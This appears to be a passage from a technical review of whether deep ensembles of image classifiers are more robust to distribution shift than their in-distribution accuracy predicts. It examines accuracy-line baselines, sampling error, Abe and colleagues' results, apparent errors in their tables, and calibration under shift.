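The line depends on which models are used to fit it, so a poor selection gives a misleading baseline. Training on extra data, for example, can change the line. On wildlife photographs from new camera traps, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2 and on satellite images, the two groups shared one line. An ensemble of fine-tuned networks should therefore be compared with a line fitted to single fine-tuned networks, at least until someone has shown that pretrained and from-scratch networks share a line. Otherwise, a gain from pretraining may be mistaken for a gain from averaging.

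How long each model has trained can also matter. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tested pretrained networks after every epoch of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the networks rose above the line partway through and returned to it by the end, even though their ID and OOD accuracy were both still improving. Networks trained from scratch did not rise significantly above it. Including partly fine-tuned checkpoints would therefore raise the middle of the fitted line, but including checkpoints of networks trained from scratch would have little effect.

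Label errors can break the relationship. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to recognise coloured handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the label. The usual trend broke down when some training labels were wrong and the networks fitted them all, but it held when training stopped early. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and Oh (2022) found real data on which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases because of biased model selection. A testbed made only of models chosen for high ID accuracy could have this bias.

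The testbed also needs a wide range of accuracy, because the slope is hard to estimate from models with similar accuracies. Andreassen and colleagues added several simple, low-accuracy classifiers to their CIFAR-10 testbed for this reason. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) used a narrow testbed of 24 small vision transformers, all with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Some of them had learned by copying a pretrained network's attention maps, which record which parts of an image the network relates to each other. Ponnock mainly measured robustness as the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, which rose the longer the copying networks trained, with a correlation of +0.98. With distance from a fitted probit line as the measure, the correlation was −0.56, −0.69 or −0.85, depending on which of the 24 models were used to fit the line. Ponnock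 treats the line only as a sensitivity check, because the testbed is too narrow to estimate it reliably.

The ratio of OOD to ID accuracy can make an ensemble look more robust just because it is more accurate. In the worked example, the single network and the ensemble both sit exactly on the line, but the predicted OOD accuracy is 57.8% of ID accuracy for the network and 60.4% for the ensemble. Some papers, including Ponnock's, also call this ratio "effective robustness", so the definition should be checked before comparing numbers.

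### Ensembles more accurate than any single model

Averaging often produces a model that beats every network in the testbed on ID data, particularly if the testbed consists of the ensemble's members and smaller versions of them. The line must then be extrapolated to predict the ensemble's shifted accuracy. The probit and logit lines from the worked example agree at 60% and 76% ID accuracy and differ by only 0.2 points at 78%, but at 90% they predict 70.5% and 73.2%. A model's effective robustness at 90% could therefore change by nearly 3 points depending on the scale, and the testbed data can't determine which scale is right.

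The slope of the relationship can also change outside the accuracy range of the models used to fit the line. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet do no better than chance on it, and more accurate models improve steeply, so Taori and colleagues fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. A line fitted only to the weaker models would predict near-chance accuracy for stronger ones, so any classifier well above ResNet-50's accuracy would seem very robust, whether or not it was an ensemble.

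The remedy is to add single networks at least as accurate as the ensemble, usually by training larger ones. This takes more compute, but it puts the ensemble inside the range of the fit. A single network with the same ID accuracy can also be compared with the ensemble directly on the shifted images, without relying on the line.

### Models trained on different data

ID accuracy has a clear meaning only if all the models learned from the same kind of data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a large collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. When the horizontal axis was ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models and looked more robust. This reversed when the axis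 was accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures.

The reversal happens because a model does worse on a test set that doesn't resemble its training data. The line starts from this low ID accuracy and predicts a low OOD accuracy, which the model then easily exceeds. Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies at once, $x$ and $y$, one for each source of training data. Their baseline is a plane on the logit scale:

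$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

They tested it on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or mixtures of the two. With two ID test sets instead of one, the average prediction error for CIFAR-10.2 fell from 2.22 points to 0.95. The ImageNet models' average effective robustness fell from 3.91 points to 0.56, so most of their apparent advantage came from the choice of ID test set.

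Members of a same-architecture ensemble share their training data, so one ID test set is enough to predict the ensemble's shifted accuracy. For a mixed ensemble, such as an ImageNet classifier combined with a network trained on captioned pictures, the prediction should use the plane. If only ImageNet accuracy were used, the ensemble could land above the line for the same reason the YFCC models did.

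### Sampling error and ordinary scatter

A model with 86% accuracy on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14 / 2000}$, or about 0.8 points. The 95% intervals that Recht and colleagues report are correspondingly wide. For example, a 110-layer ResNet scored 85.2%, with an interval from 83.5% to 86.7%.

The ensemble in the worked example, at 47.5% accuracy, would have a standard error of 0.5 points on a shifted test set of 10,000 images, which is larger than its effective robustness of +0.4 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 62,000 images. ID accuracy also has sampling error. At 78% on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, its standard error is about 0.19 points, which becomes 0.3 points in the predicted OOD accuracy through the line's slope.

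These figures somewhat overstate the noise in a comparison with the line, because all the models are tested on the same shifted images and an unusually hard sample lowers the line along with the ensemble. One way to allow for this is to resample the test images many times, use the same resample for every model, and refit the line each time. Taori and colleagues instead resampled the models and refitted the line 1,000 times. Their band shows how much the line depends on the choice of standard models, but leaves out the uncertainty from the test images.

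Ordinary single models don't lie exactly on the line either. On ImageNetV2, where the fit of Taori and colleagues has an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, GoogLeNet is 1.01 points above the line and a wide ResNet-101 is 0.87 points below it. Their list also has three ResNet-50s trained on the full standard ImageNet data, all with about 76% accuracy, whose effective robustness is −0.77, −0.56 and −0.36. The gap between the lowest and highest is about 0.4 points, as much as the ensemble gained in the worked example, yet it doesn't make the highest a robustness method. Andreassen and colleagues describe models with an effective robustness above 1 point as exceedingly rare. An ensemble a full point above a well-fitted line would be a notable result if it held up on repeated training runs, but a few tenths of a point on one test set could easily be chance.

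### Comparing what is left over across several shifts

Effective robustness is a residual from a fitted line. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) uses these residuals to test whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one shifted test set also does so on another. Correlating the OOD scores directly would not answer this, because both scores tend to rise with ID performance.

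Their method, partial correlation, removes ID performance first. For each shifted test set $d$, they fit a function $f^d$ that predicts the OOD score $s^{\text{ood}:d}_t$ from the ID score $s^{\text{ind}}_t$. The index $t$ runs over checkpoints saved while a model trains. They then take the residuals and correlate them between two test sets:

$$e^d_t = s^{\text{ood}:d}_t - f^d\bigl(s^{\text{ind}}_t\bigr), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}\bigl(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}\bigr)$$

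The function $f^d$ serves as the baseline. It can be a straight line or a smooth curve, and the choice made little difference to the results. The main difference from Taori and colleagues' method is that the points come from checkpoints of a single model, over three training runs, instead of from a testbed of different models.

Boglioni and colleagues applied this to two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, which they fine-tuned to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether the second follows from the first. They tested each model on seven shifted datasets. For some pairs of test sets, the residuals were strongly correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and neither model size nor training dataset produced a consistent pattern.

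The experiment used no ensembles or images, so it is only loosely relevant here, but it suggests caution about generalising from a single shift. An ensemble that is more accurate than the line predicts on blurred images may not be on photographs from a new source, and testing that requires fitting a separate line for each shift.

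## Testing ensembles' accuracy against the line

Abe and colleagues (NeurIPS 2022) made the comparison that the corruption benchmarks lack. They tested single networks and deep ensembles on the same ordinary and shifted images, and found that both follow the same trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. An ensemble's higher accuracy under shift was about what its higher in-distribution accuracy predicts. The evidence is strongest for ImageNetV2 and weaker for CIFAR-10 and heavily corrupted images, partly because the published tables contain at least one error.

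### Models, ensembles and shifts

Abe and colleagues took most of their single models from earlier work. They reused 137 CIFAR-10 networks from Miller and colleagues, covering 32 architectures with two to five training runs each, and the 78 standard ImageNet models of Taori and colleagues.

To build same-architecture ensembles for CIFAR-10, the team trained five copies of each of ten convolutional networks: a ResNet-18, three wide ResNets, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, two VGG networks and two DenseNets. For ImageNet they used five copies each of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, with the ResNet-50s coming from another study. Each ensemble averages four of the five copies, which gives five possible ensembles per architecture, or 50 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet. Any two ensembles of the same architecture share three of their four members, so they are far from independent.

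The team also built mixed ensembles by sorting the 137 CIFAR-10 models and the 78 ImageNet models into bins by ID accuracy and drawing four models at random from a bin. The members of a mixed ensemble are therefore about equally accurate but can differ in architecture and training method.

Finally, they tested methods that imitate an ensemble inside a single network, including dropout with repeated passes and MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output), which trains one network to classify several images at once so that parts of it behave like separate members. They had two dropout models and ten MIMO models for ImageNet, and three of each for CIFAR-10. The main text also lists BatchEnsemble, but the appendix's model counts don't include it, so the paper offers little support for its conclusion about that method.

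The shifted test sets were CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10, ImageNetV2 and four corruptions from ImageNet-C (brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise) at severities 1, 3 and 5. The main text refers readers to the appendix for CIFAR-10-C, but the appendix's trend plots cover only CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-C. This gap is unfortunate because Ovadia and colleagues ran their double-width control on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

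### Where the ensembles landed

On a plot of ID error against OOD error, the ensembles lie along the same line as the single models. Abe and colleagues fitted one line to the single models, one to the ensembles and one to both groups together.

| Shift | Models in the fit | Number of models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Single models | 93 | 0.994 |
| ImageNetV2 | Ensembles | 274 | 0.995 |
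| ImageNetV2 | All | 367 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (the paper prints the same values for CINIC-10) | Single models | 54 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Ensembles | 380 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | All | 434 | 0.853 |

A high $R^2$ within each group shows that each group follows a line, but the two lines could differ. The joint fit is evidence that they coincide, since a single line through both groups would fit worse if ensembles sat clearly above the single models. Suppose OOD error has a standard deviation of 6 points across the models. If all 274 ensembles were a full point better than the single models' line predicts, the joint $R^2$ on ImageNetV2 would be about 0.990 instead of 0.995. If they were 0.3 points better, it would change by only 0.0005, which is too little to notice. The ImageNetV2 result therefore makes an average effective robustness of a point or more unlikely, but it doesn't rule out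 a few tenths of a point.

This argument mainly concerns mixed ensembles. According to the appendix, the 274 ensembles include both mixed and same-architecture ones, but the recipe yields only 15 same-architecture ensembles for ImageNet, so most must be mixed. Even if all 15 were a full point above the line, the joint $R^2$ would fall by only about 0.001. The evidence for same-architecture ensembles, the standard kind, is a separate plot in which the two kinds follow similar trends. A one-point gap would be hard to see there because the models range from AlexNet to networks that make less than half as many errors.

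Mixed ensembles, dropout and MIMO also gained no effective robustness in these plots. The mixed ImageNet ensembles are a limited test of diversity, though, because their members differ in architecture but share a training set.

Abe and colleagues extended the same analysis to probability scores and calibration, with broadly similar conclusions.

### Problems in the published tables

The appendix has two tables of fits for CIFAR-10, one labelled CINIC-10 and the other CIFAR-10.1. Every number in the two tables is identical to the third decimal place, for accuracy and for the three other measures. Two different shifts could not produce identical results, so at least one table is wrong.

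The column headed "coefficient" gives 0.102 for ImageNetV2, which looks much more like the line's intercept than its slope. The intercept is the OOD error that the line predicts for a model with no ID errors. A slope of 0.102 makes no sense, because a network that cut its ID error by 10 points would cut its OOD error by only 1 point, and Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.11 between the same two test sets. With their slope, a typical network with 24% ID error and about 36% error on ImageNetV2 gives an intercept of $36 - 1.11 \times 24 \approx 9.4$ points, or 0.094, close to the printed value.

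The t-statistics support this reading. In a straight-line fit to $n$ models, the t-statistic of the slope follows from $R^2$:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\,(n-2)}{1-R^2}}$$

With $R^2 = 0.995$ and $n = 367$, the slope's t-statistic should be about 270, but the table gives 89.9. The only other coefficient in a straight-line fit is the intercept, so the printed t-statistic must be the intercept's.

For CIFAR-10 the coefficient is 0.038. The raw-percentage line of Recht and colleagues for CIFAR-10.1, rewritten in terms of error, is

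$$\text{err}_{\text{OOD}} = 100 - \bigl(1.69\,(100 - \text{err}_{\text{ID}}) - 72.7\bigr) = 3.7 + 1.69\,\text{err}_{\text{ID}}$$

Its intercept of 3.7 points, or 0.037, almost equals the printed 0.038. One of Abe and colleagues' networks has 5.68% error on CIFAR-10 and 31.16% on CINIC-10, so a CINIC-10 line through that point with an intercept of 3.8 points would need an implausible slope of 4.8. The duplicated numbers therefore probably belong to CIFAR-10.1, and the CINIC-10 fit is missing, which leaves only the plot and a handful of accuracies for CINIC-10.

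If the coefficients are intercepts, the tables omit the slopes, which weakens one of the paper's arguments. Abe and colleagues support the claim that the lines coincide by noting that the coefficients of single models and ensembles differ by at most 1%. On CIFAR-10 the two coefficients are 0.029 and 0.039, a difference of one percentage point of error but about a third in relative terms. An intercept gives the predicted OOD error of a model with no ID errors, which no real model achieves, so comparing intercepts doesn't show whether the lines coincide over the range of real models. The appendix presents the p-values as tests of whether ID and OOD performance are related, but for an intercept they test only whether the line passes through zero. The $R^2$ values do show that the relation exists, whether or not the coefficients are intercepts.

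The number of models is also unclear. The reused and newly trained CIFAR-10 networks should add up to 187, but the tables show 54 single models. A smaller and less varied set might partly explain why the CIFAR-10 fit has an $R^2$ of 0.85 to 0.88, while Miller and colleagues reached 0.995 on CIFAR-10.1 with 1,060 models. Abe and colleagues also fitted raw error rates without a probit or logit transformation, which may have affected the fit.

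Leaving out the transformation is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage, since a raw line tends to make very accurate models look too robust. In the middle of the range the bias goes the other way, but it affects single models with the same ID accuracy equally, so ensembles can still be compared directly with them. However, the tables aren't enough to calculate each ensemble's distance from the line without a transformed fit, and the paper doesn't report effective robustness in points for any ensemble.

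### Strong corruption

At high severities on ImageNet-C, some single models depart from the linear trend. Even there, Abe and colleagues found that ensembles and single models overlapped heavily, and they concluded that ensembles lack effective robustness whether or not the single models follow a linear trend.

Overlap with widely scattered single models is weaker evidence that ensembles follow the trend than agreement with a tight line. When single models with the same in-distribution accuracy differ by several points on corrupted images, an ensemble can fall within their range and still do better than most of them. The ensembles' average distance from the trend, with a confidence interval, would show whether they do better overall, but for ImageNet-C the appendix gives only plots. The test is therefore least precise under strong corruption, where Ovadia and colleagues found the largest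 advantage for ensembles.

### Pairs with nearly equal accuracy

Abe and colleagues also compared ensembles directly with single networks of similar accuracy, mainly to study how the gains varied across images, and they list accuracies for eight of these models. The single-network accuracies are averages, and the number after the ± sign is presumably the spread across training runs.

| Shifted test set | Model | ID accuracy (CIFAR-10) | OOD accuracy |
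|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Ensemble of 4 ResNet-18 | 94.26% | 86.10% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Single WideResNet-18-4 | 94.28 ± 0.14% | 86.26 ± 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Single WideResNet-18 | 92.77 ± 0.18% | 84.61 ± 0.42% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Ensemble of 4 VGG-11 | 93.72% | 84.12% |
| CINIC-10 | Ensemble of 4 VGG-11 | 93.44% | 67.88% |
| CINIC-10 | Single WideResNet-18-4 | 94.32 ± 0.15% | 68.84 ± 0.39% |
| CINIC-10 | Single WideResNet-18-2 | 93.93 ± 0.08% | 68.59 ± 0.28% |
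| CINIC-10 | Ensemble of 4 GoogLeNet | 93.68% | 69.10% |

The clearest comparison is between the ResNet-18 ensemble and the single WideResNet-18-4. Their ID accuracies differ by 0.02 percentage points and their CIFAR-10.1 accuracies by 0.16, or about three of the 2,000 images. If averaging made ResNet-18 more robust to this shift, the ensemble should have scored higher on CIFAR-10.1.

The other CIFAR-10.1 models are less well matched. The VGG-11 ensemble is almost a point more accurate than the single WideResNet-18 on ordinary images but half a point less accurate on CIFAR-10.1. By the raw line of Recht and colleagues, it should score about 85.7%, and it scores 1.6 points lower. That gap is about twice the standard error for a test set of this size, and a robustness benefit would have put the ensemble above the line, not below it.

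The main pair on CINIC-10 isn't closely matched on accuracy. The VGG-11 ensemble is 0.88 points less accurate than WideResNet-18-4 on ordinary images and 0.96 points less accurate under shift. Abe and colleagues call the two nearly identical because their Brier scores are close. The comparison is consistent with a common trend but doesn't rule out a small effect in either direction.

The GoogLeNet ensemble is the only case in the table that favours an ensemble. It is 0.25 points less accurate than the single WideResNet-18-2 on CIFAR-10 but 0.51 points more accurate on CINIC-10. This could be a small gain from averaging, but it could also come from the architecture, since a single GoogLeNet was already 1.01 points above Taori and colleagues' line on ImageNetV2. Separating the two explanations would require the CINIC-10 accuracy of a single GoogLeNet, which the table doesn't include.

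These differences are also close to the variation between ensembles of the same kind. The VGG-11 ensemble has an ID accuracy of 93.44% in one comparison and 93.72% in the other, probably because the two used different sets of four copies. Eight models are enough to support the claim that ensembles have no large advantage, but too few to measure an effect of half a point when ID accuracy alone varies by 0.28 points.

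### Equal size, equal compute and equal accuracy

Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy under shift, while Ovadia and colleagues found that double-width networks were no better than narrow ones at medium to high corruption. The two comparisons control for different things, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

A control for size compares an ensemble with a single network that has as many weights in total. A control for compute compares it with a single network that uses as many arithmetic operations per prediction. If the networks are convolutional and differ only in width, both controls select nearly the same single network, because widening increases the number of weights and operations in about the same proportion. The controls select different networks when the candidates also differ in design or image resolution, since larger images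 need more operations but no more weights.

Both of these controls are useful to someone with a fixed budget, but neither isolates effective robustness. Suppose an ensemble and an equally large single network both lie on the probit line of the earlier worked example, with ID accuracies of 78% and 77% and shifted accuracies of 47.1% and 45.5%. With the same number of weights, the ensemble is 1.6 points more accurate under shift, but its effective robustness is zero. Only a control matched on ID accuracy, or a comparison with the line, can show whether averaging improves accuracy under shift beyond what ID accuracy predicts.

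The actual experiments differed widely in size:

| Comparison | Weights of the single network, relative to one member | Weights of the ensemble, relative to one member | Same ID accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, double width | About 4 | 10 | Not reported |
| Abe and colleagues, WideResNet-18-4 and four ResNet-18s | About 16 | 4 | Yes, 94.28% and 94.26% |

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) describes the WideResNet-18-4 as four times as wide as ResNet-18, which implies about 16 times the weights. The single network that matched the ensemble was therefore about four times as large as the whole ensemble. Going from WideResNet-18-2 to WideResNet-18-4 roughly quadruples the weights but adds only 0.39 points of ID accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 points on CINIC-10.

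The double-width result doesn't contradict the matched pairs. The wide networks may have been only slightly more accurate on ordinary images, in which case the line predicts little gain under shift, but their in-distribution accuracy is missing, so this is uncertain. The shifts also differed, since the matched pairs cover re-collected images and images from a new source but not corrupted images. Testing a network matched to a ten-member ensemble on CIFAR-10 at every severity of CIFAR-10-C would resolve the remaining disagreement.

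Dern and colleagues found little difference between an ensemble and a single model of the same total size. They studied random feature regressors, which compute many random functions of the input and train only the weights that combine them. They compared one model with $MD$ features to an ensemble of $M$ models with $D$ features each. When $D$ is larger than the number of training examples, the ensemble and the single model have the same expected prediction. Their variances also shrink at about the same rate, because averaging $M$ models and giving one model $M$ times as many features both divide the variance by roughly $M$. In experiments on California house prices, the two had nearly the same error, and so did small neural networks and their ensembles when given equal parameter budgets.

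Dern and colleagues add that the argument holds for any test distribution, so it supports the idea that ensembles bring no special robustness. But it concerns regression with very simple models, and large image classifiers may behave differently. In Abe and colleagues' pair, the single network needed about four times as many weights as the ensemble to match it.

Differences in training can outweigh differences in size. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model Is Available?* (2026) compared an ensemble of five networks pretrained on ImageNet with one small network pretrained on chest radiographs. The ensemble was ten times larger and nearly eight times slower, but it was worse at ranking X-rays with disease above those without. The small network would have lost if it had been trained with the recipe that suited the ImageNet models. The study did not test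 dataset shift, but the same problem affects robustness comparisons, where a weak training recipe for the large single network can make an ensemble look impossible to match.

### Later evidence and vision transformers

There seem to be few direct replications of Abe and colleagues' test from 2023 to 2026, and apparently none with ensembles of vision transformers. Several studies come close to the question without answering it:

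- *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) tested a cheaper kind of ensemble on CIFAR-10-C. It was more accurate than a single network at every severity and about as accurate as a standard ensemble. The study has no single network matched on ID accuracy.
- *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) included a small vision transformer and compared ensembles on some of the corruptions of CIFAR-100-C. Its comparison is between ensembles whose members lie in separate low-error regions of weight space and ensembles whose members share one region. The two kinds were about equally robust, but that doesn't show whether either was above the line.
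- *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that classifiers trained on frozen features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, follow an accuracy line across many shifts. The paper uses "ensemble" for a collection of models, not for averaged predictions, so it supplies a possible baseline but no test.

The cost of large models probably explains part of the shortage. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that practitioners usually fine-tune a large pretrained network, and that training and running several is often too expensive. Members fine-tuned from the same network also tend to end up in the same low-error region, which makes them less diverse.

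A result for convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, from 2023, analysed 650 single models, including 385 convolutional networks and 204 vision transformers. Transformers made up 60 of the 100 models with the highest average robustness on ImageNet. If a transformer ensemble beat a line fitted mainly to convolutional networks, the architecture might be the reason, so the baseline should include many single transformers.

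The transformer benchmarks of Gabetni and colleagues and of Şuteu and Şerban give a rough idea of the slope that the single models' line would need in such a test for the ensemble to have zero effective robustness. If the single network in each study is on the line, this slope is the ensemble's gain under corruption divided by its gain on clean images, both on the probit scale.

| Ensemble and data | Required slope, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
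|---|---|---|---|
| Gabetni and colleagues, 3 ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Şuteu and Şerban, 4 ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Zamyatin and colleagues, 4 ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | not reported | not reported | 0.4 |

For the transformer ensembles to stay on the line, it would have to get steeper as the corruption gets stronger. If single transformers follow a line with a slope near 1 on ImageNet-C, both ensembles are above it, by up to about 2 points at severity 5, but if the slope is near 2, they are on or below it. Neither study includes a fitted line, so the question is open. The ResNet-18 ensemble needs a slope of only 0.4 to be on the line, so it would fall below any line with a slope near 1. These figures come from one single-network baseline per study and are too rough to count as evidence that transformer ensembles are effectively robust, but they are a reason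 to run the test.

One theoretical result favours ensembles staying close to the line. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses the two-class Gaussian model from which Miller and colleagues derived a probit line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. It measures the distance of a classifier $g$ from that line as

$$\mathcal{G}(g) = \left|\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(g)\bigr) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(g)\bigr)\right|$$

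and proves that an ensemble's distance is no larger than the average distance of its members. The paper presents this as an advantage of ensembles. For effective robustness it is closer to a limit, because the distance has no sign. An ensemble of networks near the line must also be near it, and averaging cannot lift it far above. The proof covers only this simplified model, in which the shift has a very regular form.

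Abe and colleagues limit their conclusion to neural networks large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, and expect that random forests and similar methods might behave differently. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, found that this distinction matters on ordinary test data. They measured the share of the average member's errors that a majority vote removes, and proved that for any reasonably well-behaved ensemble this share cannot exceed the members' rate of disagreement divided by their average error rate. If two members typically disagree on 3% of images and each gets 6% wrong, the vote can remove at most half of the errors. Ensembles of networks that fit their training data perfectly had lower ratios and gained less than ensembles whose members did not, although tree-based methods gained a lot even when their members fitted perfectly.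 Their main experiments used ordinary test data, so they don't show whether the ensembles with larger gains also stay on the line under shift.

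## Testing calibration and probability scores against the line

Deep ensembles are known largely for the quality of their probabilities. An ensemble whose accuracy falls on the baseline line could still be more robust than a single network if its confidence stayed closer to its accuracy under shift. Abe and colleagues therefore repeated their test with NLL, Brier score, rESCE and ECE, to their knowledge the first extension of effective robustness beyond accuracy. After controlling for in-distribution performance, they found that ensembles had no advantage in NLL or Brier score. For calibration error, the test often has no usable baseline, because single models with similar in-distribution calibration can differ widely under shift.

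### NLL and Brier score

The plot of ID against OOD scores works as it does for accuracy, except that lower is better for all four scores, so an effectively robust ensemble would lie below the trend of the single models. The table gives the $R^2$ of straight-line fits to the same models as before.

| Score | ImageNetV2: single models | ImageNetV2: ensembles | ImageNetV2: all | CIFAR-10: single models | CIFAR-10: ensembles | CIFAR-10: all |
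|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| Brier score | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.876 |
| rESCE | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.632 | 0.801 | 0.791 |

The CIFAR-10 columns come from the duplicated tables, so they probably describe CIFAR-10.1, though the appendix prints them for CINIC-10 too.

On ImageNetV2, one line fits single models and ensembles together almost as well as separate lines fit each group. As with accuracy, this makes a large average advantage for ensembles unlikely, at least for the mixed ensembles that make up most of the sample. The CIFAR-10 fits are looser, and an advantage of 0.3 standard deviations of the OOD scores would lower the joint $R^2$ by only about 0.01, too little to detect when the separate fits for NLL already differ by 0.03. NLL also follows a straight line less closely than accuracy, and Abe and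 colleagues did not try a curved fit.

Ensembles always beat their own members on these two scores, under any shift. Both scores are convex, so the score of an average prediction can't be worse than the members' average score. For the Brier score the gain is exactly the variance of the members' predictions, summed over classes:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} B(p_m) - B(\bar p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Var}_m(p_{m,k})$$

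If three members give two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), their average is (0.7, 0.3). When the first class is correct, the members' Brier scores are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.34, and the ensemble scores 0.18. When the second class is correct, the members' mean is 1.14 and the ensemble scores 0.98. The ensemble's score is 0.16 lower than the mean in both cases. A better Brier score than the members' mean on shifted images is therefore not evidence of effective robustness.

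Abe and colleagues' closest pair, an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single WideResNet-18-4, is a fairer test. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1 (±0.002).

The Brier score, however, is an insensitive test of calibration. Only one term in its decomposition is a squared calibration error, and the rest depends on how well the model separates the classes. An rESCE of 0.05, a noticeable miscalibration, adds roughly $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to a Brier score of 0.210. Two models can therefore have the same Brier score but differ by several points in calibration. That may be why the Brier scores of the ImageNet models follow a tight line while their rESCE values do not.

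### What an $R^2$ of 0.11 allows

On CIFAR-10, rESCE under shift follows a moderate linear trend with ID rESCE, and ensembles do no better than single models with similar ID calibration. On ImageNetV2, the models split into two groups. Models with the same ID rESCE can have either low or high calibration error under shift, depending on their architecture.

The joint fit on ImageNetV2 has an $R^2$ of 0.111, a correlation of 0.33. With 367 models, a correlation of this size is very unlikely to be chance, even allowing for the many ensembles that share members. But it is nearly useless for prediction, because knowing a model's ID calibration reduces the typical prediction error by only 6% ($\sqrt{1 - 0.111} = 0.94$). For accuracy, where $R^2$ is 0.995, the reduction is 93%.

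The data show that ensembles and single models overlap. With a baseline this weak, that overlap doesn't establish that ensembles lack effective robustness in calibration, because the scatter around the line could hide a real advantage of moderate size.

ID and OOD calibration could still be related despite the low $R^2$, because one line through two groups can fit badly even if each group has a clear trend. A better test would fit each group separately and compare an ensemble with the single models in its members' group. An ensemble with members from both groups would have no obvious baseline.

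The two groups may arise because rESCE and ECE ignore the direction of the error. Suppose two networks both have 80% accuracy on ordinary images, with mean confidences of 82% and 78%, and all predictions fall in one bin. Both have a calibration error of 2 points. If accuracy then falls to 68% for both under shift and confidence falls by 4 points, to 78% and 74%, their calibration errors become 10 and 6 points. A testbed that mixes overconfident and underconfident networks could therefore produce two branches, though Abe and colleagues did not test this explanation. A signed error, which distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, is available for some of the WILDS datasets.

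### The exception on CIFAR-10.1

ECE gives an even less useful baseline. Abe and colleagues found little correlation between single models' ID and OOD values, and concluded in their main text that this rules out discussing effective robustness in terms of ECE. But their appendix reports that ensembles had "some amount of effective robustness" in ECE on CIFAR-10.1, the one result that favours ensembles. On the other two pairs of datasets, ensembles overlapped heavily with single models.

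The appendix gives the advantage only as a plot, so its size is unknown. The advantage also depends on the measure, since there was no such separation in rESCE. And CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images, which makes ECE noisy. With ten equally filled bins and an accuracy near 86%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of up to about 2 points, because measured accuracy in each bin of 200 images varies by chance. This noise affects ensembles and single models alike, so it is more likely to blur a trend among single models than to create an advantage for ensembles.

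The exception is plausible for another reason. Averaging lowers confidence, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 tend to be too confident on new images.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Let $k^*$ be the class that the ensemble predicts. Each member's probability for $k^*$ is at most that member's own highest probability, so the same is true of the averages:

$$\max_k \bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k^*} \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

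In the example above, the ensemble's confidence is 0.70, while the members' mean confidence is $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7)/3 = 0.83$. The two are equal only if all members give their highest probability to the same class. The more often members disagree about the class, the further the ensemble's confidence falls below the members' mean.

Whether this helps depends on how confident the members were to begin with. Let $c$ and $a$ be the members' mean confidence and accuracy, $d \ge 0$ the drop in mean confidence from averaging, and $g$ the gain in accuracy. The ensemble's overconfidence is then

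$$(c - d) - (a + g) = (c - a) - (d + g)$$

Averaging subtracts $d + g$ from the members' overconfidence. If the members are overconfident by more than that, the ensemble is better calibrated. If they are already well calibrated, the ensemble becomes underconfident by $d + g$.

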